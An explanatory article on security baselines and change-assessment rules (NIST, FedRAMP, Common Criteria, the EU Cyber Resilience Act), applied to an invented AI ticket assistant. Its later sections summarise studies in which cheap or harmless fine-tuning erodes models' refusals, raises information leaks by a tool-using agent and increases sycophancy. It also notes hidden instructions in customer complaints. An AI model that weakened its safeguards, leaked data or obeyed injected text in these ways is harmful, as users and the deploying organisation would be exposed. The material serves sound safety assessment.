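# Security baselines for AI systems that change through training and updates

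## How security baselines for software work

A security baseline is the minimum set of security requirements that every system in a class must meet. The class can be broad, such as all of a government's information systems, or narrow, such as one bank's cash machines. A baseline consists of controls, which are individual required safeguards. A control may be technical (only the finance team can open the payroll file) or organisational (a manager reviews the list of account holders twice a year). Governments, industry bodies and large companies write baselines. Baselines are useful because few organisations have the staff to work out each system's needs from scratch, and because buyers and regulators who deal with hundreds of systems want to be able to assume that all of them meet the same minimum.

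A baseline's requirements bind everyone within its scope, whereas readers of a best-practice guide can choose which advice to follow. In practice the difference can be small. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Software Security Code of Practice* is voluntary, but the department presents its 14 principles as a consistent baseline for firms that sell software to businesses, and uses "shall" to mark each requirement. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product or an organisation has met a set of requirements. A baseline can work without certification. Vendors who follow the UK code fill in a self-assessment form, and the government is still developing a certification scheme.

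In a full risk analysis, an analyst works out who might attack a particular system, through which weakness and with what result, then picks controls to match. That takes time and skill. Whoever writes a baseline does a rougher version of this work once, for a typical system of a given class, and everyone else reuses the result. The baseline therefore suits a system only as far as that system resembles the typical one. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the baselines for the US federal government, assumes that information stays useful for days or weeks, that a system has several users and a network connection, and that the organisation has the resources to implement the controls. The baselines do not cover insiders who turn against their employer, or well-resourced attackers who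 stay hidden in a network for months. An organisation that worries about either has to add its own controls.

### Minimum requirements in the US federal scheme

A company's ticket system is simple enough to follow through the NIST scheme. It is a web application where customers send complaints and questions and support staff answer them. The company is not a federal agency, but NIST also offers the scheme to private organisations.

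The company begins by rating the harm that a failure could do. It gives a rating of low, moderate or high to each of three security objectives: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (nobody can improperly alter it) and availability (the system works when people need it). Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), the standard that federal agencies know as FIPS 200, the highest of the three ratings becomes the rating of the whole system:

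impact of the system = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

Tickets hold names, addresses and order histories, so the company rates confidentiality as moderate. It can tolerate a few garbled tickets, and staff can use the telephone for a day if the system is down, so it rates integrity and availability as low. The system's overall rating is the highest of the three, moderate. NIST uses the maximum rather than an average because a breach of one objective usually damages the others. For example, a thief who steals an administrator's password to read tickets can also change and delete them.

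The rating then determines which of three ready-made sets of controls applies from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a large catalogue of safeguards. By the count in cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, the low set has 149 entries, the moderate set 287 and the high set 370. An entry is either a control or an "enhancement" that strengthens one. Each higher set adds to the one below it. For example, every system needs a process for managing user accounts. From moderate upwards, the organisation must also disable accounts under certain conditions and give each user only the access their job requires. Only systems with a high rating must watch accounts for unusual activity. Many entries in the catalogue belong to none of the three sets, and organisations add them as they see fit.

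FIPS 200 also requires agencies to keep a "baseline configuration" of each system, along with an inventory of its hardware, software, firmware and documentation. This record of what the system consists of is easy to confuse with a security baseline, which lists what the system needs. The configuration record is important when somebody changes the system, since it gives reviewers something to compare the new version with.

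Agencies cannot apply for a waiver from FIPS 200, so most of the scheme's flexibility comes from tailoring, which means fitting a baseline to a particular system. An organisation can remove controls that don't apply, such as rules for wireless networks in a system that has none. It sets the values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how many days an account can be idle before it is closed. Where a control is impractical, the organisation can substitute a compensating control that gives comparable protection. For example, NIST says that a small organisation with too few people to divide sensitive duties between two employees can audit more often instead. Tailoring can also reduce the effect of the maximum. The ticket system is in the moderate set only because of confidentiality, so the company may use the low set for controls that serve only availability, as long as a risk assessment supports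 this and it doesn't weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

The organisation has to account for every control in the set. If it drops one, it writes down why, and the responsible officials approve the record. It may not drop a control that a law requires. HITRUST, a company that sells certification against its own framework, complains in *step 2 specify controls* that NIST's tailoring process is "neither prescriptive nor managed", and that organisations tailor inconsistently or, more often, fail to tailor at all. HITRUST has a commercial interest in this criticism, and the passage offers no figures. But the process does allow inconsistency, because each organisation judges for itself which controls apply. Two organisations with the same moderate rating can end up with noticeably different safeguards, so a buyer who knows only the rating can't be sure which controls are in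 place, even though the baseline is called a "minimum".

When a group of organisations departs from the standard assumptions in the same way, someone can tailor the baseline once for all of them and publish the result as an overlay. An overlay adds, removes and interprets controls for one type of technology, sector or threat. NIST has one for industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in places such as power plants.

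### Requirements for each phase of a system's life

Software security baselines usually attach their requirements to phases of a system's lifecycle. A simple division has five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Models vary, and the UK code's glossary lists seven stages, from requirements gathering to maintenance and support.

The best-known American reference for this part of the work is NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework*, or SSDF. It is a collection of practices that a software producer adds to whatever development process it already follows, because few such processes deal with security in any detail. NIST sorts the practices into four groups:

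- preparing the organisation, so that people, processes and tools are ready before a project starts
- protecting the software and its components from tampering and unauthorised access
- producing software with as few vulnerabilities as possible
- responding to the vulnerabilities that remain after release

These groups match the phases only loosely, since protection against tampering applies from the first line of code to the last update. NIST describes outcomes in the SSDF, leaves the method to the producer and warns against treating the framework as a checklist, so the SSDF is not a baseline in the strict sense. It comes closer to being one when NIST adapts the practices to a particular use in a "community profile", or when a buyer writes them into a contract.

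NIST released version 1.1 of the SSDF in February 2022, and the project's page still listed it as the final version in April 2026. A draft of version 1.2 came out on 17 December 2025, and public comment on it closed at the end of January 2026. The draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), adds a practice on improvement over time and another on making updates robust and reliable. Version 1.1 has no separate practice for updates, although they are common in modern software.

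The UK code shows more plainly what requirements by phase look like. A firm that sold the ticket system would have to do the following:

| Phase | Requirement on the vendor |
|---|---|
| Design | Build security in from the start, and make the most secure settings the default |
| Development | Know which third-party components the software contains; control and log changes to the machines that compile and package it |
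| Deployment | Test the software and every update before sending it out; distribute it securely |
| Maintenance | Publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities; supply security updates promptly |
| End of life | Give customers at least a year's notice before support ends |

The main argument for starting early is the general rule, stated by Booth and colleagues, that the earlier a producer deals with a security matter, the less effort it takes to reach the same level of security. For example, a company may want each support worker to see only the tickets from one region. This takes a sentence in the specification at the design stage, but after launch it means reworking the database, the search function and every screen that lists tickets, then checking that none of them still shows tickets from other regions.

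A European standard for AI systems also attaches its requirements to phases.

### People who answer for the system

Controls tend to lapse when nobody is responsible for them, so baselines name people as well as safeguards. In the federal scheme, the system owner is the official responsible for buying, developing, modifying, operating and maintaining a system. The owner's team writes a security plan that describes the system, its surroundings and the controls in place. Assessors test the controls. A different official, the authorising official, then reads the results and decides whether the system may run, a decision called an authorisation to operate.

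NIST describes authorisation decisions as "risk acceptance decisions". The authorising official knows that some controls have failed or are missing, considers what protection the others provide, and accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. The official does not certify that the system is secure, and may authorise it even if an assessor has marked a control as failed, since other controls may cover the gap. The official accepts the risk of the system as described in the plan, and separate rules govern later changes to the system.

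System plans go out of date. To address this, NIST revised its guidance on them in June 2026, for the first time since 2006. According to Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions*, these plans set out the controls and the people responsible for them, and the new guidance promotes machine-readable records and dashboards so that officials rely less on documents that describe a single moment.

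The UK code places responsibility on the seller. Each vendor appoints a senior responsible owner from its top leadership, perhaps a board member or a department head, who is accountable for the firm following all the principles. This person needs no deep technical knowledge but must make sure the teams have the skills, tools and money for the work. The American official is responsible for one running system, while the British owner is responsible for how a firm makes and supports all the software it sells. A company that buys its ticket system from a vendor would want both roles filled, because a well-made product can still be installed on a server where every employee has an administrator's password.

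### Periodic risk assessment

The last part of a baseline is a requirement to reassess risks. An organisation usually lists the things that could go wrong and estimates how likely each is to happen in a year and how much damage it would do. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which lets the organisation compare very different dangers.

risk = likelihood × impact

Suppose the company estimates a 5 per cent chance each year that a thief uses a stolen staff password to copy the ticket database, which would cause €400,000 in damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × 400,000 = €20,000 a year. A server failure that stops work for a day happens about twice a year and costs €3,000 each time, or €6,000 a year. Password theft is therefore the higher priority, even though it may never have happened to the company. If a second login step costs €4,000 a year and cuts the chance of theft to 1 per cent,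 the expected loss falls by €16,000 to €4,000 a year.

The calculation is easy, but its inputs are guesses. Few firms can tell a 5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent one, which is why many rate each quantity on a coarse scale of one to five. The result also doesn't show how large the worst case is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €20 million has the same expected loss of €20,000, but a company that would go bankrupt from such a loss should not treat it like the password problem.

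Estimates also become outdated, even if the software doesn't change. A year later, the support department begins asking customers to attach a copy of an identity document to warranty claims. A stolen database would now cost the company €1.2 million, so the expected loss rises from €4,000 to €12,000 even though the login code is the same.

The United States Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section requires federal agencies to test their security controls as often as risk warrants, but at least once a year, and to cover every system in their inventory. Each agency's security programme also undergoes an independent evaluation every year, which includes tests on a representative subset of systems. The law requires risk assessments to be "periodic" but sets no specific interval. Agencies therefore have a firm deadline for checking whether their safeguards work, but much more freedom over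 when to reassess whether those safeguards are still the right ones.

The baselines change as well. In FIPS 200, NIST committed to reviewing the catalogue of controls at least once a year, consulting the public on changes and giving agencies up to a year to comply. It issued a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system runs on servers, has user accounts and keeps logs, so much of the above applies to it directly. NIST is preparing overlays for several kinds of AI system. Its *COSAiS Use Cases* starts from the premise that organisations can manage the risks of these systems with methods similar to those for other software. Whether that premise holds depends on the parts of an AI system that ordinary software lacks.

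The central part is the model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A language model takes text and gives a probability to every fragment that could come next. After "The customer is asking for a", it might give "refund" 60 per cent and "replacement" 25 per cent, and spread the rest over thousands of other fragments. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

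The model computes its output by combining the input with its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, a program gives the model passages of text, compares its probabilities for the next fragment with the fragment that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a reviewer who opened the file would find no line that corresponds to a rule such as "leave out telephone numbers".

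Fine-tuning and retraining both change a model's weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specific set of examples, usually to suit it to one task. Retraining is the broader term for training a model again, wholly or in part, on new data.

Two other parts affect the output without changing the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the model receives before any user's input. A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents. When a request comes in, a program looks up the passages that seem most relevant and adds them to the text that the model reads. This lets the model answer from documents written after its training, such as a price list that the company published this morning.

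Now suppose that the company with the ticket system adds an assistant to it. The company is invented, but the arrangement is an ordinary one. When a support worker opens a ticket, the assistant shows a summary of a few lines: what the customer bought, what went wrong, what the customer wants and how urgent the case looks. The assistant runs on a language model that belongs to a supplier, which hosts it on its own servers. The company has fine-tuned the model on several thousand of its own past tickets, each with a summary that an experienced employee wrote. The parts change at different speeds and through different people:

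| Part | What it does in the assistant | Who changes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Sends the ticket to the model and displays the summary | The company's developers, every few weeks |
| Supplier's model | Provides the general ability to read and write text | The supplier, a few times a year |
| Fine-tuned weights | Give the summaries the company's format and vocabulary | The company, monthly, with recent tickets |
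| System prompt | Sets the length, the tone and what to leave out | A support manager, whenever the summaries disappoint |
| Retrieval store | Holds product manuals, the returns policy and solved cases | Support staff, almost daily |

The assistant reads the same customer data as the ticket system, so the confidentiality rating stays at moderate and the same 287 entries apply before tailoring. Some of its possible failures are familiar, such as a stolen password, but others come from the summaries it writes. The assistant might omit a customer's mention that a kettle caught fire, repeat an address from somebody else's solved case, or follow an instruction that a customer has hidden in a complaint. The account controls in the moderate set determine which employees can open a summary, but do not affect what the model writes in it.

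## When a software change calls for a new assessment

An authorisation or certificate covers a system as it was when it was assessed, but software rarely stays the same for long. Suppose a laboratory needs 400 hours to test the ticket system in full, and the vendor releases 50 updates a year. Repeating the full test after every update would take 20,000 hours a year, roughly the work of a dozen people. If nobody repeats the tests, customers rely on evidence about a version they no longer run. Organisations that certify or authorise software therefore sort changes into those that need a new assessment and those that don't.

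Suppose the vendor sells the ticket system in the EU as a program that customers install, holds a security certificate for it, and also hosts a version for US federal agencies. A researcher discovers that the code that opens attachments never checks the length of a file name, so anyone who attaches a file with an overlong name to a ticket can overwrite part of the program's memory and run commands on the server. The vendor could add a length check, which takes a few lines of code. Or it could remove its own attachment reader and send every attachment to an outside company, which opens the file on its own servers and returns a harmless image. Both changes fix the flaw, but the rules treat them very differently.

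### Minor and major changes under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The developer states what the product protects and how. A laboratory then checks the design documents and tests the product, and a national certification body issues a certificate for the version that the laboratory examined. If the certificate lapsed with every fix, it would be of little use, so the national schemes share a procedure called assurance continuity. The Common Criteria Development Board gives its purpose in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), since revised, as letting developers supply assured products "in a timely and efficient manner". The procedure has five steps:

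1. The developer identifies the certified version and describes every difference between it and the new one.
2. The developer works out which evidence the differences affect, such as design documents, test results and user instructions.
3. The developer updates that evidence and repeats the relevant tests.
4. The developer judges whether the effect on assurance is minor or major, and sets out the reasoning in an impact analysis report.
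5. The certification body reviews the report. A minor change goes through maintenance, and the certificate then covers the new version too. A major change goes to a laboratory for re-evaluation, which can reuse earlier results where they still apply.

A change is "minor" if it has little effect on assurance, so a long rewrite of the help pages can be minor and a one-line change to the password check can be major. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* defines three terms that European certification bodies use to distinguish versions. The certified product is the version that the laboratory evaluated, a changed product is any version that differs from it, and a maintained product is a changed product that has been through maintenance. The procedure is mostly meant to save money. The Indian Common Criteria Certification Scheme's *Assurance Continuity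 Guidance* (2024) presents impact assessment as the alternative to "detailed and costly re-evaluation".

The corrected length check would very probably count as minor, because it restores behaviour the vendor had already promised and only the attachment tests need repeating. Adding the outside service would very probably count as major, because customer files would now go to a company the laboratory never examined.

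The developer writes the report and saves money if the change is judged minor, so much depends on how closely the certification body reads it. A customer whose contract requires the certified version may have to keep running the vulnerable program until the paperwork is finished. Maintenance also doesn't extend the certificate. Japan's certification scheme accepts maintenance applications only while the certificate is valid and doesn't change its expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

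### FedRAMP's significant changes

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses cloud services for US federal agencies. Its *Significant Changes* page quotes NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Under the process described there, which FedRAMP is phasing out, agency officials must review and approve all but routine changes. In February 2026, FedRAMP announced in *Delivering Significant Change* that providers could switch to notifying their customers instead of asking the government for permission.

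The current rules are in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), which it launched on 24 June 2026. Existing providers must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period for those who need it. The provider does the sorting. It asks whether a change is significant at all, and if so which of four kinds it is:

| Kind of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
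| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different class | Undergo a new assessment |
| Routine recurring | Regular patches, added server capacity, new firewall rules | Keep a record of the evaluation; no notice to customers |
| Transformative | Replacing the company whose data centres run the service | Give notice of initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and of final plans at least 10 before; report within 5 business days of finishing, and again within 5 of completing verification |
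| Adaptive | An operating system update that is known to break other software | Give notice within 10 business days of finishing, with any new risks |

A provider classifies a change as adaptive after ruling out the other categories, and FedRAMP expects most irregular changes to be adaptive. In October 2026 FedRAMP linked this classification step to CM-4, the control in NIST's catalogue that requires an organisation to analyse the security effects of a change before making it. The company with the ticket system also has CM-4 in its own moderate set of controls.

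The corrected length check is routine, since FedRAMP's examples of routine changes include replacing a faulty component with a better version that runs in the same way. The outside service would be transformative if it handled a significant portion of the information in the system, as it plausibly would. The vendor would then have to give its customers 30 business days' notice, leaving a known vulnerability in the product for about six weeks. In an emergency, however, FedRAMP lets the provider make the change at once, then supply the notices and complete the assessment afterwards.

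Some of the tests for telling the kinds of change apart concern security, such as whether the change alters the service's risk profile. Others concern effort, based on whether the work needs executive approval or its own budget and project plan. Effort is easier to observe, and large projects often carry more risk, but a developer can introduce a serious vulnerability with little work and no approval. A provider who relied on the effort tests alone would treat that change as routine and not report it.

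In FedRAMP's AI examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive as long as no federal customer data reaches a new service. A new AI capability that affects federal customer data in a different way, such as training on it, is transformative. By analogy, the first launch of the company's ticket assistant would be transformative, while an additional model from the same supplier would need only a notice afterwards. Both classifications depend on what happens to customer data, not on whether the new model writes worse summaries than the old one, although the provider does have to verify existing functions after an adaptive change.

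### Substantial modification in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that companies sell in the EU and that connect to a device or network. Before a product is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Manufacturers assess most products themselves, but an outside body assesses some riskier kinds. The Act covers software that runs on the user's side, including the vendor's installable program. It generally doesn't cover a web application that people reach only through a browser, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, unless the application supports the functions of a covered product.

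A substantial modification is a change made after a product is on the market that affects its compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The modified product counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. Whoever makes the modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer, even if another firm built the original. The EU's AI Act uses the same term but defines it separately.

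The European Commission published draft guidance on applying the Cyber Resilience Act in March 2026 and the final version on 27 July. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The status of the July text is somewhat unclear. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, describes it as approved but awaiting formal adoption until every language version exists. The Commission's own page, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, now offers all 24 languages, and nobody seems to expect the wording to change.

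The Act's main obligations, including the duty to carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, do not apply until 11 December 2027. Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for older products. If criminals were already exploiting the attachment flaw, the vendor would have to notify its national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning of it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a complete report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

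To decide whether an update is substantial, the manufacturer compares it with the original risk assessment. In its draft, the European Commission listed four factors to consider, which remain in the final text:

- **new threat vectors**, such as an additional interface or a dependency on an outside service
- **new attack scenarios**, meaning new ways in which somebody could break in, tamper with the product or misuse its data
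- **changed likelihood** of an attack that the manufacturer had already identified, for example because it now takes less skill
- **changed impact** of such an attack, for example because it would expose more data or be harder to detect

If none applies, the update is probably not substantial, provided the assumptions and safeguards in the original risk assessment still hold. If one does apply, the manufacturer reassesses the risks and checks whether the original assessment already covered them. In the Commission's examples, a messaging app that gains group chat is not substantially modified if the manufacturer assessed group chat from the start, but a dashboard that could only display data from machines is substantially modified when it gains the ability to control them.

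A change of any size can be a substantial modification if it introduces a risk the manufacturer had not considered. In one of the Commission's examples, an update adds a small convenience, a "remember me" option that keeps users logged in by storing a token on their device. A thief who copies the token can get into the account, and the manufacturer had never considered this, so the update is a substantial modification. This test is better than FedRAMP's questions about effort but harder to apply, because the manufacturer has to notice a risk it previously missed.

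The vendor's corrected length check is not substantial. It closely resembles one of the Commission's own examples, a security update that fixes an input check to prevent memory from being overwritten. The Commission added in the final text that even a security update with significant technical changes is not substantial, so long as it neither alters the purpose nor adds new risks. The outside service resembles the Commission's opposite example, in which a manufacturer fixes a weakness in its encryption by handing its keys to a third party. That update is substantial because it creates new data flows and dependencies, even though its purpose is security. Bundling a feature with a security update does not change whether the feature counts as substantial, according to the preamble to the Act (European Union, 2024).

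Even then, the vendor can reuse tests and documents for the parts that the modification does not affect, but it must show that those parts are unaffected. For products sold before December 2027, the Commission's draft guidance would have brought the whole product under the Act after a substantial modification. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, objected, and reports in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* that under the final guidance only the modified part must comply. Manufacturers must keep the risk assessment up to date whether or not an update is substantial, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

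### Why testing only the affected part is usually enough

The three regimes differ in who decides and what follows, but they rely on the same argument:

1. The developer knows exactly what changed.
2. The developer can trace the effects of the change to particular functions.
3. All other functions behave as before, so earlier evidence about them still holds.
4. Therefore only the affected functions need new tests.

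The corrected length check fits this well. Comparing the two versions shows that three lines changed in one function. Searching the code shows that only the web form and the program that turns emails into tickets call that function. The login page and the billing code don't use it. The vendor tests attachments with short, long and malformed names through both routes, runs its usual regression tests on everything else, and releases the patch.

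A software vendor knows exactly what changed in the code its own staff wrote, but it knows less reliably what changed in the rest of the product. Most programs include other people's components, and a vendor that updates an open-source library to get one fix also gets whatever else the library's maintainers changed since the last version. The system that builds the program can also introduce changes. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted a back door into network software while the company's build system was compiling it, so a reviewer who compared versions of the source code would have seen nothing unusual.

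Configuration is another gap, because a system can change a great deal while its code stays the same. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent customers a new file of detection rules. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Organisations deal with these gaps by listing every component, fixing the version of each, and recording configuration alongside code. The baseline configuration in FIPS 200 serves this purpose.

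**The developer can trace the effects of the change.** Developers usually do this by following which parts of the program call which others. That misses effects that pass through something shared, such as memory, a file or a password store. In 2012, the OpenSSL library, which many websites use to encrypt their traffic, gained a small feature for keeping idle connections open. Like the vendor's attachment reader, the feature lacked a length check, so anyone could ask a server for up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time. The reply might contain passwords or the server's secret keys. Researchers disclosed this flaw, known as Heartbleed, in 2014. The code that handled the passwords had no flaw, and a list of functions that called the new feature would not have included it.

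A test shows how a function behaves in particular surroundings, so the result may not hold when those surroundings change, even if the function itself does not. Engineers reused guidance software from Ariane 4 for the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The evidence that the software worked was accurate for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster. One number grew too large for the space that the software reserved for it, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

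Two parts that each work correctly can also cause a fault together. Suppose the corrected length check rejects overlong names, and the email program retries any ticket the system rejects. The program could then retry one bad email all night and fill the disk with error messages. In the morning nobody could log in, because the login page couldn't write to its log. Separate tests of the attachment reader and the login page would both pass.

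Evidence can also become outdated without any change to the product, as attackers learn new techniques. This is one reason certificates have expiry dates. It is also why the Commission expects manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act to keep testing throughout a product's support period, and to review whether new threats call for new tests instead of just repeating the old ones.

These failures weaken the conclusion that only the affected part needs testing. Careful vendors also run regression tests on functions they believe are unaffected, and release updates to a few customers before the rest. But testing only the affected part is still a sound working rule for ordinary software, because programmers build software from parts with defined boundaries, and anyone with the code can check a claim that two parts don't interact. When such a claim turns out to be wrong, engineers can usually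 find the reason, as investigators did when they traced the loss of Ariane 5 to the conversion of a single number.

The assistant's monthly fine-tuning is a harder case. The company can list every weight that changed, but the list doesn't help it trace which behaviours are affected, because the model uses its weights together whether it is summarising a refund request or a report of a kettle fire. Experiments on fine-tuned models have also found that narrow training can alter behaviour far from the subject of the training data. The company therefore can't tell which of its old test results still hold.

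## How an AI system's behaviour changes, and by how much

Impact analysis starts with detecting a change. For ordinary software, a program can do this by computing a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file. Altering a single character produces a different hash. A version number is less reliable because a person has to remember to raise it. An AI system's behaviour can change in at least nine ways, and a hash of the model's weights reveals fewer than half of them.

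| Route | What changes | Who can see it | Does a hash or version number reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Most or all of the weights | Whoever trains the model, usually the supplier | Yes, to anyone who holds the weights; customers depend on the supplier's version number |
| Fine-tuning | Some of the weights, or a small file that works alongside them | The company that provides the examples, and the host | Yes, if somebody hashes every file |
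| System prompt edit | The instructions that the model reads before each ticket | Anyone who can open the settings | Only if the company keeps the prompt under version control |
| New retrieval data | The documents that the model can read | Staff who edit the store | The store's hash changes almost daily, so it tells a reviewer little |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations that a program adds to later ones | The user and the operator, one account at a time | No |
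| Compression | The precision of the weights | The host | Yes, to the host; a customer may see the same model name |
| New tools | The actions that the model can request, such as sending an email | The developers who connect them | In the application code, but not in the model |
| Supplier's silent swap | The whole model behind an unchanged name | The supplier | Only to the supplier |
| Drift | The tickets that come in; nothing in the system | Anyone who keeps statistics on the tickets | No |

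A company that hashes only a model's original weights file can miss fine-tuning, because developers often leave those weights unchanged and train a small extra set, called an adapter. The hash then stays the same even though the model's behaviour has changed. Training less than 1 per cent of a model's weights is typically enough for a large gain on the task, according to Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (an LLM is a large language model).

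Editing a system prompt can change safety results. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to between 0 and 5.5 per cent of forbidden requests before any fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed such differences to the system prompts. Prompt edits can also break the surrounding program. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that minor variations in a prompt can make the output format inconsistent. If the support manager edits the prompt to ask for friendlier summaries, the assistant might put the urgency rating in the middle of a sentence, where the code that sorts tickets by urgency can't find it.

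New retrieval data can also change a system's behaviour. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite 2025 research in which retrieval changed how safely models behaved. There is less evidence about memory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that stored memory sometimes made ChatGPT's flattery worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Compression stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Its effect seems to depend on how far the host compresses the model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier experiments which suggest that two bits per weight leave a model more vulnerable than four or eight. Adding a tool changes the consequences of a mistake. When an assistant only writes summaries, a wrong one misleads a support worker, but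 if the developers let it issue refunds, the same error costs money, although the weights and the prompt may be identical.

When a supplier silently swaps a model, the customer's own records show no change. Suppliers publish release notes, but *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that they rarely disclose which tasks got worse or offer version numbers that track behaviour, so developers work out the effects afterwards. Some suppliers let customers pin a version, which keeps them on one fixed model until they choose to move. Pinning prevents silent swaps for as long as the supplier keeps the old version running.

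Drift can occur even if nobody changes the AI system. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models write short programs in five programming languages. For one type of weakness, a faulty check of a digital signature, 73 per cent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4 per cent of the Python ones. A software team that moved from Python to Go would therefore get less secure code from the same model. Something similar could happen to the ticket assistant if the company began selling in a country whose language was rare in the assistant's training examples.

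### Harmless fine-tuning and weaker safeguards

Suppliers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Researchers often use refusal to measure the side effects of training because it is easy to score. They send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. The results matter even for a ticket assistant, which will seldom receive such requests, because they show whether training on one subject changes behaviour that nobody meant to change.

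Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They then sent each model 330 requests in 11 categories that the suppliers' own policies forbid, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. The rises were somewhat smaller with Dolly. Deliberately harmful training data had a much larger effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, raised the share from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. Both models are now old, so the work is mostly of historical interest, but later researchers built on its design.

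Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, asked how repeatable this is. They fine-tuned two small models on the same two collections and repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Both models became more harmful after fine-tuning on either collection, but by varying amounts. One model, trained on the same examples with the same settings, fulfilled between 73 and 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. The company could therefore run its monthly fine-tuning twice on identical tickets and get two assistants that behave differently.

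Training one of the models on its own answers to the same questions raised harmfulness far less. So the mechanics of fine-tuning explain only a small part of the effect, and the new content or format of the answers seems to explain most of it. This is mildly reassuring for a company whose new tickets look like last month's, though the experiment did not include repeated monthly training.

A year later, much of the same team got a more mixed result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on five harmless datasets, four of which, such as school mathematics, have answers that a program can check. They tested the models on 1,840 unsafe questions from four collections. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than before fine-tuning. The two largest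 were about as harmful as before, and the fourth, which had at first answered 27 per cent of the questions harmfully, improved.

Some of the apparent damage to safety came from how it was measured. Models that had learned to answer with a single letter also answered the safety questions that way, and the program that judged the answers marked many of these replies unsafe. The choice of questions could also reverse the result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics was clearly safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another.

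Other comparisons don't settle the direction either:

- In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), light fine-tuning methods preserved, weakened or improved safety depending on the method and the original model. Google's Gemma got worse in all 11 categories, while Llama hardly moved.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports no significant overall benefit from medical fine-tuning. One family of medical models was consistently safer than its general counterparts, and three others were less safe.
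- In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless recordings raised the success of attacks on speech models from single digits to as much as 87 per cent. The researchers had filtered the recordings by their closeness to harmful material, so this is nearer to a worst case than to a typical one.

Results on models that act through tools are more relevant to the company's worries about confidentiality. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers trained Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on harmless programming tasks. It got better at an ordinary benchmark, but its success rate on harmful coding tasks rose by 28 per cent and its refusals fell by 17 per cent. In a staged scenario in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a 70-billion-weight Llama model leaked information in 4.6 per cent of runs before fine-tuning and 15.5 per cent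 after training on harmless examples of tool use. The researchers expect the change to show up only in particular settings, so a general test could easily miss it.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

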